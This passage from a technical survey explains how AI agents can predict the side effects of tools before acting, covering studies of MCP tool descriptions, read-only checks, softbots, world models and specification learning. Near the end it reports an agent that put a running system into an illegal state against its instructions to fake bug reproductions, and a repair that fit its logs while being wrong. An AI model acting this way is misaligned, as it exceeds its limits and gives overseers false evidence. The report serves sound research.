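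Trofimov and Novikov also counted how servers use the annotations. On 27 July 2026 they contacted all 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry and got tool lists from 4,838 of them, covering 98,291 tools. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one annotation set, but 45.0% came from a single publisher that set all four annotations on every tool. Among the remaining tools, 52.8% had at least one annotation set.

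`destructiveHint` is meaningful only for tools that are not read-only, and just 12.9% of all tools met that condition and set the hint. Only 3.1% declared a destructive operation. This figure does not estimate how many tools are destructive, because tools that omit the annotation take the default value. The researchers did not call any of the tools, so the census does not show whether the declared values are true.

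### How often descriptions are wrong

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers with the tools' code. For each tool, their program collected the main function, the project's own functions that it calls (up to three levels down) and any sensitive operations. They then asked a language model twice, once to confirm that the description matched the code and once to find a mismatch, and used another prompt to resolve any conflict between the two answers.

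In the study, 11.3% of the tools had no description. Of the 17,030 tools whose descriptions could be compared with their code, 1,907 (11.2%) had a description that did not match. Only 8.27% of the servers accounted for 60.3% of these mismatches. The most common mismatch was a description that claimed a function the code did not provide.

Undeclared side effects were the main fault in 24.8% of the mismatches, or about 2.8% of the tools compared. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted each tool under one main fault even if it had several. One tool described as saving code to a file also changed the file's permissions. Another, described as converting PDFs locally, uploaded them to an outside service. A third was described as asking for the user's approval before submitting an order to a trading exchange, but it submitted the order without asking.

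The headline rate is itself likely to be an underestimate. Shi and colleagues checked 200 tools that their program had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Eight of the flagged tools turned out to be fine, and five of the passed ones had a mismatch. They report that the program catches 97.5% of mismatches, but that figure comes from a sample split evenly between flagged and passed tools, whereas the program passed nearly eight times as many as it flagged. Scaling up the errors gives:

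correctly flagged: 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831

missed: 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378

That makes about 2,200 mismatches, or 13% of the tools compared. The program caught roughly 83% of these mismatches. The estimate of missed cases is rough because it is based on only five tools.

When the model in this test was asked only to confirm that description and code agreed, it found 47.2% of the mismatches in the 400 tools. When asked only to look for disagreement, it found all of them, but about one in five of its warnings was false. Looking for disagreement is therefore the better approach for an agent that checks documentation against code to predict damage.

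*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) looked for a wider range of faults in the descriptions of more than 10,000 MCP servers. Thousands gave the wrong meaning for a parameter or omitted what the tool returns. A wrong parameter meaning is especially bad for prediction, because the agent may predict the right effect on the wrong target.

### Correcting descriptions

One remedy is to try the tool and rewrite its description based on the results. *From Exploration to Mastery* (Qu et al., 2025) presents DRAFT, a system that does this. A language model makes up a call, runs it, compares the result with the documentation and proposes a revision, repeating these steps until the text stops changing much. The revised documentation helped several models use the tools more successfully. The method suits searches and lookups, but testing a tool that deletes volumes requires a disposable account because each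 trial call deletes something.

Fuller tool descriptions do not always help. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had a language model add missing parts, such as limitations and explanations of parameters. Task success rose by a median of about 6 percentage points, but agents took about two-thirds more steps, and performance fell in about one case in six. The experiments measured task completion, which can improve without agents getting any better at foreseeing side effects, so it remains unknown whether fuller descriptions improve prediction.

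### Turning text into formal descriptions

A planner or checker needs the table of effects in a formal language. The usual one is PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a descendant of *STRIPS*. The *STRIPS*-style description of line 3 translates into PDDL as:

```
(:action delete-volume
  :parameters (?v - volume)
  :precondition (and (present ?v) (may-delete ?v))
  :effect (not (present ?v)))
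```

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models write such descriptions in *Text2World*. They gave models prose accounts of planning domains and compared the resulting PDDL with reference versions, part by part. They scored each part by F1, which combines the share of the model's statements that are correct with the share of the reference's statements that the model found. Even the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60% on both preconditions and effects before it had a chance to correct errors. Typical mistakes included leaving out necessary conditions and adding ones the text did not support. Models have improved a great deal since, so these results are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes models make than to how often they make them today.

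The PDDL above has an omission of this kind. It lacks the precondition that no running service needs the volume, so a planner would treat deleting the production database as a permissible step. The effects also still omit the loss of the backups. A parser would accept the file despite both errors, so somebody has to test the description against what the system does.

*Text2World* also gives models an easier task than API documentation does. Its prose describes small, self-contained domains, and a model that reads carefully can find what it needs. By contrast, three of the ten entries in the table for line 3 were absent from the page, so even a perfect translation of the page would lack them.

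### When sources disagree

Before deciding which of two sources is right, an agent should check that they describe the same thing. A manual page may cover GNU's `readlink` while the machine has OpenBSD's, and a repository may contain code that nobody has deployed yet. Two pages about Railway's recovery window, one from April and one from May, could have contradicted each other even if both were right when written.

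If the versions and routes match, the code that runs is better evidence of what will happen than its documentation. The documentation still shows what the maintainers intended, so a conflict may point to a bug that they will fix. When a service's code is not available, an observed call can be used as evidence instead, but it covers only one case. One unrecoverable deletion is enough to refute a general promise of recovery, but a harmless call does not refute a warning, because the danger may arise only when the system is in a different state.

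Silence about side effects is weak evidence that there are none. Suppose that 20% of tools have some side effect, that descriptions mention it three times in four, and that no description mentions one that doesn't exist. These numbers are invented. For a tool whose description mentions no side effect, Bayes' rule gives:

P(side effect | silence) = (0.20 × 0.25) / (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80) ≈ 0.06

The documentation's silence has cut the probability from 20% to 6%. That may be low enough for a tool that reformats text. For a tool that deletes volumes, the agent should leave the entry marked absent and check the live system.

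## Reading the live state to fill the gaps

Some entries can't be filled in from source code and documentation, such as whether a production service keeps data on the volume in line 3. For these, the agent checks the running system with *read-only queries*, which are actions meant to return information without changing anything the task depends on. An agent could run millions of such queries on a large system, and most of the results would be irrelevant to the outcome, so it has to choose which ones to run.

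### Choosing the questions

The agent starts from its tables of effects and writes down every fact on which a predicted effect depends. For each fact, it goes through the possible answers and works out what it would do in each case. If every answer leads to the same decision, it can skip the read. The volume's size, for example, makes no difference to whether the agent should delete it, but a production service that uses the volume would rule the deletion out. (Whether a further read is worth its cost is part of the decision whether to act.)

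On a Linux machine, these reads settle most of the open entries for the clean-up script:

| Fact | Read | Result that should stop the script |
|---|---|---|
| `$1` leads to a directory other than `/` | `readlink -e "$1"`, then `ls -ld` on the path it prints | No output, `/`, or something that isn't a directory |
| Nothing is mounted there | `findmnt -ln -o TARGET`, which lists all mount points | A mount point at or below the directory |
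| No service needs the volume | The provider's record for `$VOLUME_ID` and its list of services in every environment | An empty identifier, or any service that uses the volume |
| A usable backup exists elsewhere | The provider's list of backups and where it stores them | No backups, or backups only on the volume itself |

The agent should run these reads on the same machine, as the same user and with the same environment variables as the script. Otherwise it may test a different `readlink` or check a different volume. If it suspects that the volume is in use, it should check that first, since one failed check makes the rest unnecessary.

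*StateMirror* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents. It lists the statements about the workspace, or *predicates*, that a proposed command depends on, and tests each one before the command runs. If P(a) is the list for action a, and ψ(p, s) is the result of testing predicate p in state s, the set of failures is:

H(a, s) = { p in P(a) : ψ(p, s) = false }

If H is not empty, *StateMirror* classifies the command as a hallucinated tool call. For line 2, H would contain "nothing is mounted there" if a customer's disk were mounted inside the directory. An empty H rules out only the failures on the list. The formula also requires each test to return true or false, but a real query may time out or hit a permission error. In that case the agent should treat the fact as unknown.

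### Whether agents notice wrong assumptions

The list is useful only if the doubtful assumptions are on it. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, tested whether language-model agents find such assumptions without help. They built 33 variants of ten data-preparation tasks, each with known traps in the data. The prompt named a trap in some variants and left the agent to discover it in others. In one file, a single field lists every company in the S&P 500 share index on a given date. An agent that expects one company per field could read only the first and produce a normal-looking table that tracks a single stock.

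When Chen and Arifuzzaman added questions about hazards to the working loop of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of hazards it reported rose from about 0.74 to 0.90, and its average score rose by about a quarter. Much of the gain came from asking during planning, and only about 6% came from having the model criticise and redo its work afterwards. The model could evidently find many problems that it didn't look for unprompted. The scorer relied partly on keywords to recognise reported hazards, so it may have counted vague mentions. Newer models may need less prompting.

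Agents also tend to stop looking early. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) found that too little exploration limited agents' knowledge of their environment more than poor recall did, and attributes this to agents being optimised to finish tasks in few steps. Even when agents find something relevant, they may not use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers planted solutions in the agents' environments, and three models consistently found them but rarely interacted with them. An agent might have good reason to distrust a ready-made answer, so this is weaker evidence about how agents treat warnings. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites more direct findings. Sheng and colleagues found that agents act on claims in files or logs without checking current evidence, and Tang and colleagues found that agents often act even after naming a risk.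 It is therefore safer for a program outside the model to run the checks and block the action if one fails.

### Knowing everything about one directory

In the early 1990s, Oren Etzioni, Daniel Weld, Keith Golden and colleagues at the University of Washington built *softbots*, software robots that worked in Unix by issuing ordinary commands. In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994) describe one called Rodney. They divided the effects of commands into changes to the world and changes to what the softbot knows. For example, `mv` moves a file, while `wc` counts the words in one. Commands like `wc` are *sensing actions*. Rodney's model allowed a fact to be true, false or unknown.

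Some goals are requests for information and must not be met by changing the world. Suppose Rodney has to find and delete the file named `core-dump`. A planner allowed to make a file match that description could rename `paper.tex` to `core-dump` and then delete the paper. Etzioni and colleagues therefore marked such goals *find-out*, which Rodney would normally satisfy only by looking. They used another mark, *hands-off*, to forbid any change to a given fact. A present-day agent told to "make sure no service uses the volume" could make the same mistake by disconnecting the production database from it.

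Softbots also needed a way to know what was absent. A directory listing shows which files are there, but no program can store the endless list of files that are not. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, solved this with *local closed-world knowledge* (LCW), a record of where the softbot's information is complete. After running `ls -a` in the directory `/tex`, the softbot stores the names it saw and adds this entry:

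LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex))

The entry means that the softbot knows every file f whose parent directory is `/tex`. To answer a question, the softbot goes through three steps:

1. If the fact is in its model, it returns the recorded value.
2. If not, but an LCW entry covers the question, it returns "false".
3. Otherwise, it returns "unknown".

If the listing of `/tex` showed only `paper.tex` and `proofs.tex`, the softbot can infer that `foo` is not there. `foo` could still be in `/papers`, which the softbot has never listed.

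An action can destroy this knowledge. Suppose the softbot knows the length of every file in `/papers`. If it compresses one of them, that file's length becomes unknown, so the softbot no longer knows every length. Moving in a file of unknown length has the same result until the softbot measures it. If a file is moved out, the softbot still knows the lengths of all the remaining files.

Golden and colleagues tested the method on 22 file searches and moves, 13 of which were solvable. With LCW, the softbot executed 55 steps and finished every problem. Without it, the softbot executed 724 steps and ran out of time on eight problems, because it kept repeating reads and could not detect when further searching was pointless. A fuller account, *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning*, reports that the method is sound and makes over 99% of the desired inferences, taking about two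 milliseconds for each.

For the clean-up script, this bookkeeping keeps the agent from concluding too much from an answer. A complete list of staging services can show that none of them uses the volume, but not whether a production service does, which is what PocketOS's agent needed to know. If the list stops after 20 entries or omits services that the agent's token can't access, the agent can't rule out that a staging service uses the volume either.

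### Reading the system in order to predict it

Li and colleagues built a modern version of this approach, Agentic World Modeling (AWM), in which a language model reads the real system before predicting what a hypothetical command would return. The agent drafts N possible courses of action. Each time a draft needs a reply from the system, a separate session of the model predicts it. Depending on the system, this session has tools to fetch an item, list items, run an approved query, or trace where a resource came from and what depends on it. The session can make at most six reads before it must give a prediction.

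The session can also run restricted Python on what it has read. For example, to predict the result of replacing a word in a long document, it makes the replacement in its own copy and returns the exact text, which avoids retyping errors. At the end, the model scores all the drafts, and the agent carries out only the highest-scoring one.

Reads always return the state as it was before any of the draft's actions. If a draft deletes a file and then lists the directory, the real listing still contains the file. The model has to keep track of the imagined deletion and leave the file out of its predicted listing.

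Li and colleagues tested AWM on three benchmarks. τ-bench has 164 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps (585 tasks used), and OfficeBench has 300 office tasks. One baseline, SIMIA, predicts each reply from a single fixed prompt. The other, WM-Training, is a trained predictor that answers without reading, and was available for only one of the three models. The table gives the share of tasks in which the chosen draft succeeded when carried out, averaged over the eight groups into which the benchmarks divide:

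| Model | Drafts (N) | SIMIA | WM-Training | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 15.8% | – | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16 | 27.2% | – | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 12.6% | – | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 20.0% | – | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1 | 11.3% | 31.4% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 16 | 21.2% | 48.9% | 61.3% |

Over all settings, including runs with four drafts, AWM beat SIMIA by 40.07 percentage points on average and WM-Training by 12.36.

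The lead over SIMIA is partly due to a weak baseline. In the examples Li and colleagues print, SIMIA's prompt lacks the records the answer depends on. SIMIA predicted an empty listing for a directory with 30 entries, and no payments for a month with 16 payments totalling $1,029. It in effect assumed that records missing from its prompt did not exist, whereas a softbot would have marked them as unknown.

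A fairer comparison keeps the six reads and the Python but makes the model choose all its reads in advance. With 16 drafts, this lowers average success by about 10 points for both GPT-5.4 and Qwen. AWM's lead over SIMIA in the same setting is 46 points for GPT-5.4, so most of that lead comes from being able to read and compute at all. Choosing reads one at a time matters more on harder tasks. Without it, GPT-5.4 loses 16 points on AppWorld's hardest level and 5 on its easiest. This test needs repeating, though, because the two models lose exactly the same number of tasks in seven of the eight task groups, which would be a strange coincidence in independent runs.

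Removing Python lowers scores by 4 to 8 points on average, depending on the model and benchmark. With 16 drafts, making four independent predictions for each step and combining them raises GPT-5.4's success on AppWorld from 65.3% to 77.8%. Running the drafts in the real environment raises it to 93.7%, so prediction errors still reduce success considerably. On a sample from OfficeBench, AWM used about as many tokens (units of text that a model processes) as the other methods or fewer. This depended on each session returning only its result. When the main session kept all the intermediate reading, token use rose about ninefold.

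Single predictions were much less reliable on some systems than on others. With Qwen, 82.2% of predicted replies matched the real ones on OfficeBench but only 41.1% on AppWorld. The figures for SIMIA were 5.94% and 6.87%. A predicted reply with errors can still be useful, such as one that gave the right songs in the wrong order. However, all three benchmarks are simulations with dependable read-only tools, which a company's live systems may not offer.

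### When one read leads to the next

Li and colleagues also prove that choosing reads one at a time can save a huge number of them. A customer's record may point to an account, the account to a policy, and the policy to an exception that determines the outcome. Suppose that there are D lookups with K options at each, and that the final record holds β random bits, all of which the prediction needs. For a permitted error probability δ, the number of reads M satisfies:

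one at a time: M ≤ D + 1

all chosen in advance: M ≥ (1 − δ − 1/β) × Kᴰ

With three lookups, ten options at each, a 10-bit answer and an error of 0.1, this gives:

one at a time: 3 + 1 = 4

all chosen in advance: (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) × 10³ = 800

An agent that reads one record at a time follows the pointers. If it must choose its reads in advance, the final record is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 places, so M reads include it with probability at most M/1,000. If they miss it, the agent knows nothing about the ten bits and guesses the answer correctly only once in 1,024 times. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which links the chance of a wrong guess to the amount of missing information, and the resulting bound is slightly low. A direct count shows that an agent choosing in advance needs at least 900 reads.

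The gap is so large because every option is equally likely, the request gives no hint of the right path, the other records are useless and each read returns one record. A database query that joins customers, accounts and policies could return the answer in a single read. Li and colleagues call the result a worst case, and note that reads chosen in advance can be enough when the request identifies the relevant records. Such reads would mostly be enough for the clean-up script, because it names the directory and the volume. The agent would need a chain of reads if the volume turned out to hold a database and it then had to find out which services connect to that database and who relies on those services.

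### Reads that change something

AWM relies on reads being harmless, since many drafts query the same live system in parallel. *Knowledge And The Action Description Language A* makes this true by definition, because its sensing actions affect only what the agent knows. Real reads can do more than that:

- A GET request may change data, despite HTTP's convention.
- A read may lock data. In many databases, `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` returns rows and makes other programs wait before they can change them.
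- A read may put a heavy load on the system. Searching a whole table can slow a busy database down for customers.
- Looking inside a directory can mount something there. Some machines connect a network folder only when a program first opens its path, so a careless check before line 2 could put more files within reach of `rm`.
- Most servers log requests. This rarely matters, unless the log fills the disk or sets off an alarm.

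Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, proposed that a softbot should be "tidy" and restore what it changed as far as possible, for instance by recompressing files after searching them. That works for changes the softbot knows about and can undo.

For other effects, the agent needs limits that the system enforces. A database login with read-only rights prevents changes to the data but not heavy load. To reduce the load, the agent can set a timeout, request only a few rows at a time, or query a *replica*, a copy of the database that takes reads off the main server. AWM's list of approved queries is also sensible, as long as someone has checked what each query does.

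### Changes between the read and the action

A replica may lag behind the main database. Even an up-to-date answer can become false before the agent acts on it, which security researchers call a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies this problem in language-model agents with a benchmark of tasks. For example, an agent reads a calendar and later makes a call that is correct only if the calendar has not changed.

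Such agents are prone to this mistake. *CoAgent* (2026) explains that a value an agent has read stays unchanged in its context, and the agent keeps treating it as current after another program has changed the real value. Golden and colleagues assumed that the world changed more slowly than their planner worked, though their softbot also gave its beliefs expiry times.

The risk depends heavily on the delay. Suppose that changes relevant to line 3 happen at random, once a day on average (an invented rate). The chance of at least one change in t days is 1 − e⁻ᵗ:

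10 minutes: t = 10/1,440, chance ≈ 0.007

12 hours: t = 0.5, chance ≈ 0.39

An agent that waits overnight for a person's approval should therefore repeat its reads before acting.

Repeating a read shortens the gap between reading and acting, but a *conditional write* closes it by having the system check a condition and make the change in one step. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) lists common forms, including the `If-Match` header in HTTP, `resourceVersion` in Kubernetes (software that runs services across many machines) and condition expressions in Amazon's DynamoDB database. With `If-Match`, the agent sends back the version label it received with the volume's record, and the server refuses the deletion if the label no longer matches. This works only if the provider supports it.

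*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) uses version numbers to coordinate agents that edit the same files. Its system, STORM, requires agents to include with each edit the version number of the file they read. If that file or another one the agent relied on has since changed, STORM rejects the edit and returns the current text, the differences and a list of outdated files. It then briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

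Version checks can also block harmless actions. If someone renames the volume after the agent reads it, its version changes, although deleting it is no more dangerous than before. The alternative is to check the fact that makes the action safe, with a request such as "delete this volume only if no service uses it". *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* tests both kinds of check by replaying the same proposed action after changes that invalidate its basis and after changes that don't. Checking the fact avoids needless refusals, but it protects only against dangers that somebody thought to write into the condition.

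Checking only the record that is about to change can miss a conflict. Suppose volumes A and B hold the only two copies of a database. One agent sees that B exists and deletes A, while another sees that A exists and deletes B. Each volume's version is unchanged until its deletion, so both checks pass and both copies are lost. Database researchers call this *write skew*. A database can detect it in its strictest mode, serializable. Checking everything the agent has read, as STORM does, would also catch it.

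`rm` has no conditional form, but an agent can approximate one by renaming the directory, inspecting it under its new name and then deleting it. After the rename, programs can't add files to the directory through its old path, though a program that already had the directory open can still add them.

If the reply to an action is unclear, the agent should read the state again before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests a wrapper that does this after errors and timeouts, and reports better reliability without changing the model. For line 3, the wrapper would read the volume's record and retry only if the volume still existed. It should read from the main server, because a lagging replica could return the record of a deleted volume.

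## Writing a model of the system that can be run and tested

Reads give an agent the system's current state, but to predict what an action will do to that state it also needs the rule. It can write the rule down as a program. Such a program is a transition model that the agent can run on actions it has not taken, after testing it on actions that somebody has. The method has five steps:

1. Choose the facts that make up the state, and write a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
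2. Replay the record. Start from the first recorded state, feed in the recorded actions, and compare each prediction with what happened.
3. Stop at the first disagreement, because later ones may only follow from it.
4. Revise the function and replay the whole record, in case the repair broke something that used to match.
5. Once everything matches, search the model for a series of actions that leads to the goal.

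### Stopping a job in a queue

Suppose someone has submitted the clean-up script to a job queue, and an agent has to stop it for good. Each job is queued, running or done. A worker can `start` a queued job and `finish` a running one, and an operator can `kill` a running one. It is natural to guess that a killed job is done, so the agent's first model is:

```
def step(state, action):
    if state == "queued" and action == "start":
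        return "running"
    if state == "running" and action == "finish":
        return "done"
    if state == "running" and action == "kill":
        return "done"
    return state
```

The queue's log has four entries from two earlier jobs:

| Job | State before | Action | Recorded state after | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | queued | start | running | running |
| A | running | finish | done | done |
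| B | queued | start | running | running |
| B | running | kill | **queued** | **done** |

The last log entry contradicts the model, because this queue treats a killed job as a crashed one and gives it to another worker. If the agent changes the result of `kill` to `"queued"`, the model reproduces the whole log. The original model predicted that one `kill` would stop the script, but the corrected one predicts that the next worker will start it again, so the agent has to find another way to stop it, such as removing the job from the queue.

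The function's last line is risky because it leaves the state unchanged for every combination the agent did not think of. *STRIPS* makes the same assumption, but no log entry supports it here. Raising an error instead would show the agent when a plan relies on a combination it has no evidence for.

The corrected model may still be wrong. If the queue gives up after two attempts, a second `kill` leaves the job done. In a log containing both results, the same state and action would lead to different outcomes, so no function of the three states could reproduce the log. Either the outcome depends on chance or the state is missing a fact that affects it, which here is the number of attempts.

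### Four forms of model

Much of the work in which a language model writes the program began with WorldCoder, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its agent builds a Python model of its environment from its own interactions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), planning with the finished program takes little computation because it needs no further calls to a language model. But *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that repeatedly writing, refining and querying simulators takes substantial computation.

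An agent can also repair only the part of a program that is wrong. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey that shares its name with Li and colleagues' method, describes WorldCoder as moving between environments by editing its code. When Railway extended its recovery window to the API, an agent with a model written as code could have changed one condition and kept the rest.

Python is only one of the options:

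| Form | What it expresses well | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Python program | Anything code can compute, including arithmetic and text | Easy to run, but hard to prove anything about |
| Planning operators, as in PDDL | Facts that actions make true or false | Planners search them quickly, but quantities, timing and conditional effects are awkward |
| TLA+ specification | Several processes acting in any order, with crashes and delayed messages | Skilled work, and a number of states that can grow out of control |
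| Learned state machine | How a closed system's replies depend on earlier commands | Many queries, each from a fresh start |

A program can also model uncertain outcomes. *Code World Model* (2026) cites work by Curtis and colleagues in which a language model helps write probabilistic programs for partly observed settings.

### Learning a closed system from its replies

An agent that cannot read a system's code may have only the system's replies to learn from. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed how to use such replies to learn a *finite-state machine*, a set of states with a next state for each command. Her algorithm, L\*, uses two kinds of query. A *membership query* runs a sequence of commands from a fresh start and records the result. An *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed machine is right and, if it is wrong, returns a sequence on which it differs from the real system. Angluin's version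 learned only whether a system accepts a sequence, but later versions handle other outputs.

L\* assigns two sequences to the same state if every follow-up tried so far gets the same replies. Suppose the job queue answers each command with "ok" or "error". It accepts `start` and rejects the other two commands both at the outset and after `start, kill`, so L\* treats these as one state and proposes the corrected three-state model. If the queue allows only two attempts, the sequence `start, kill, start, kill, start` exposes the mistake, because the model predicts "ok" for the last command and the queue returns "error". L\* then splits the merged states to track the attempt count, which nobody listed as part of the state, and ends with five states: queued and running for each attempt, plus done.

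For a machine with n states and k commands, L\* proposes at most n − 1 wrong machines. If the longest counterexample has m commands, it needs on the order of k × m × n² membership queries. This number is small for the queue, but with 1,000 states, 50 commands and counterexamples of 1,000 commands, it is 5 × 10¹⁰. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later reduced the number of queries needed for long counterexamples. Choosing the queries is still a large advantage over learning from a fixed record. Stern and Juba (2017) note in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* that researchers believe predicting a finite-state machine's output from examples alone is computationally intractable.

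Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a real closed system, so practical learners run tests instead. Tests easily miss rare behaviour. If the queue gave up on a job after 50 attempts, the shortest test to reveal this would have 101 commands. A tester picking among the three commands at random would reach the fiftieth `kill` before finishing the job only about once in 10¹⁵ runs.

The method has worked well on protocols, which have few states and are easy to restart. In 2015 Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll used it to find new security flaws in three implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Using it on line 3 of the clean-up script would require a new disposable volume for each restart.

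### Specifications of real systems

TLA+ is a language for specifying systems in which several things happen at once. A specification lists the state variables, their initial values and the actions that can change them. It usually comes with *invariants*, which are statements that must hold in every reachable state. TLC, a *model checker*, explores the reachable states and, if it finds a sequence of actions that breaks an invariant, returns that sequence. Given the rule that a killed job never runs again, TLC would return `start, kill, start` for the corrected queue.

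Experts take months to write such specifications for real systems. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, tested whether language models can derive them from the code of eleven systems. Automatic checks measure four things:

- whether the syntax is valid;
- what share of the specification's actions run without errors;
- *conformance*, the share of actions in the real code that the specification reproduces when replaying logs;
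- what share of the required invariants hold.

A specification that fails the early checks gets no score on the later ones. Each agent had five attempts per system, and only the best attempt counted.

On a spinlock (a simple lock, 213 lines of code), Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% on every measure, and the three other models reached 80% conformance. Etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers' logs in agreement, has 2,159 lines. Only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the conformance check on this system, and it reproduced 7.69% of the actions and satisfied 69.23% of the invariants. An agent that translated the code statement by statement raised these figures to 15.38% and 92.31%. An agent given only logs failed the runtime checks.

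The invariant scores are less impressive than they look, because a specification in which the servers hardly do anything will seldom break a rule about what must never happen. Across the benchmark, the models' specifications violated 8.3% of these *safety* properties, but 41.9% of the *liveness* properties, which require something to happen eventually. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' weak reasoning about time, though specifications in which too little happens would produce the same pattern.

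Results were much better in *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by several of the same researchers. A coding agent writes the specification and adds logging to the real code, then repeatedly replays the logs and repairs whatever disagrees. With Claude Opus 4.8, Specula scored 100% on all four measures for five systems. The same model in an ordinary coding agent reached 70% conformance. None of the five systems was in the 2025 set, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

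A repair can pass a replay test by making the specification fit the recorded logs, even if the repair is wrong. For example, when a specification of Kudu's Raft code failed to reproduce a recorded log, the agent's repair let a server overwrite the end of its own Raft log whenever a message arrived. The replay then succeeded, but in the repaired specification a delayed message could erase an entry the servers had already committed, which the real code prevents. Specula caught this error by checking the repaired specification against an invariant.

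Specula had to repair its first specification for all 48 systems it was used on. Once the specifications could replay the logs, Specula checked the violations they predicted by trying to reproduce them in the real software. It found that 47.5% were bugs and 48.8% came from a mistake in the specification or the invariant. These results show that a model can fit its logs and still make many wrong predictions about new situations.

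The bugs Specula did find include effects that a reader of the code could easily miss. In SONiC, an operating system for network switches, removing a group of components fails to notify others that rely on the group, so they keep running as if it still existed, and no test covered that path. Specula also found that MongoDB can be configured to report a write as committed before the write reaches stable storage. A model copied from the textbook version of Raft would wrongly predict that such a write survives a power failure.

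Checking a system cost between $19 and $168, with a median cost of $57 and a median time of 3.7 hours. Weaker models were cheaper but found far fewer bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 10 of the 62 bugs that Opus 4.8 found in the five systems. In six cases it also "reproduced" a false bug by putting the running system into an illegal state, against its instructions. An agent that tests its own predictions therefore needs a check it cannot tamper with.

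### Whether a capable agent needs the program

Writing and maintaining a model takes effort that an agent could spend on the task. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether it pays on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The score combines the levels completed with the number of actions used, compared with people playing for the first time. Four variants of one coding agent played the 25 public games:

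- The textual variant had to keep a written description of how the game works.
- The executable variant also had to keep a runnable model and planning code, organised as it liked.
- The simplification variant also received regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The verification variant also got a fixed program structure and tools that replay every recorded attempt. Each predicted frame of 64 × 64 cells had to match exactly.

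All four could write and run throwaway code. The table shows the textual variant's score and the change in points with each added requirement:

| Model and effort | Textual | Runnable model | Simplification | Verification | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | −0.62 | −2.94 | +8.56 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 | +4.05 | +8.38 | +0.62 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | −7.69 | +7.19 | +7.29 | 65.64 |
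| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 | −2.81 | +3.39 | +1.69 | 74.78 |

On average, the runnable model alone lowered scores by 1.8 points, while simplification raised them by 4.0 and verification by 4.5. Weighted by price, the verification variant used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the textual one. Writing the model in code seems to help mainly when the agent also tests it, although the fixed structure may account for part of the gain.

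The smaller differences may be noise, since each variant played each game only once per setting. In one game, the verification variant with GPT-5.5 at the higher effort scored 4.76, while the simplification variant scored 100. That failure lowered the verification variant's average by 3.8 points, more than most of the gaps in that row.

A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could finish the games without having to maintain a program, though the verification variant still scored higher. At maximum effort, the textual variant scored 95.97 and completed all 183 levels in 10,111 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. The verification variant scored 98.77 and took 7,758 actions, but used 3.4 times as many tokens as the textual variant. At xhigh effort, the textual variant left five levels unsolved, while the verification variant solved them all. The games were public before the model's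 release, so they may have been in its training data.

In these games, a wrong prediction wastes a few moves or forces a restart of the level, and the agent learns from it, so a textual description may be good enough. Rodionov did not test agents on systems where a single wrong action is unacceptable, which is where a tested model should be most useful.

### What replay cannot refute

Let R be the set of recorded runs, S everything the system can do, and M everything the model allows. Replay tests whether the model allows what happened:

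R ⊆ M

A planner needs a different guarantee, that the system will do what the model promises:

M ⊆ S

A model can pass the first test and fail the second badly. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) gives the example of a model with correct effects but no preconditions. It reproduces every successful run, but it lets a planner attempt actions that are bound to fail. If an action is missing from the record, any prediction about it will pass replay. The agent in the job-queue example could add a rule that `cancel` removes a job, and the model would still match all four log entries.

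More logs of the same kind help little. The usual precaution of setting some records aside for a final test also helps little, because those records contain the same everyday actions as the rest. The agent can learn about actions missing from the logs by testing them in a disposable copy of the system. If it has no such copy, it can at least limit its model's predictions to what the logs support.

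### Keeping every precondition not yet refuted

Stern and Juba worked out a method for doing this. The learner first assumes that an action requires every fact it could require and changes nothing. Each recorded run then removes preconditions that did not hold and adds effects that showed up. Suppose that it has seen three volume deletions:

| Run | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | present, staging, US, no backups | gone, staging, US, no backups |
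| 2 | present, staging, Europe, no backups | gone, staging, Europe, no backups |
| 3 | present, production, US, no backups | gone, production, US, no backups |

If s is the state before a run and s′ the state after it, the learner keeps the facts common to all the earlier states, and collects every fact that is new in a later one:

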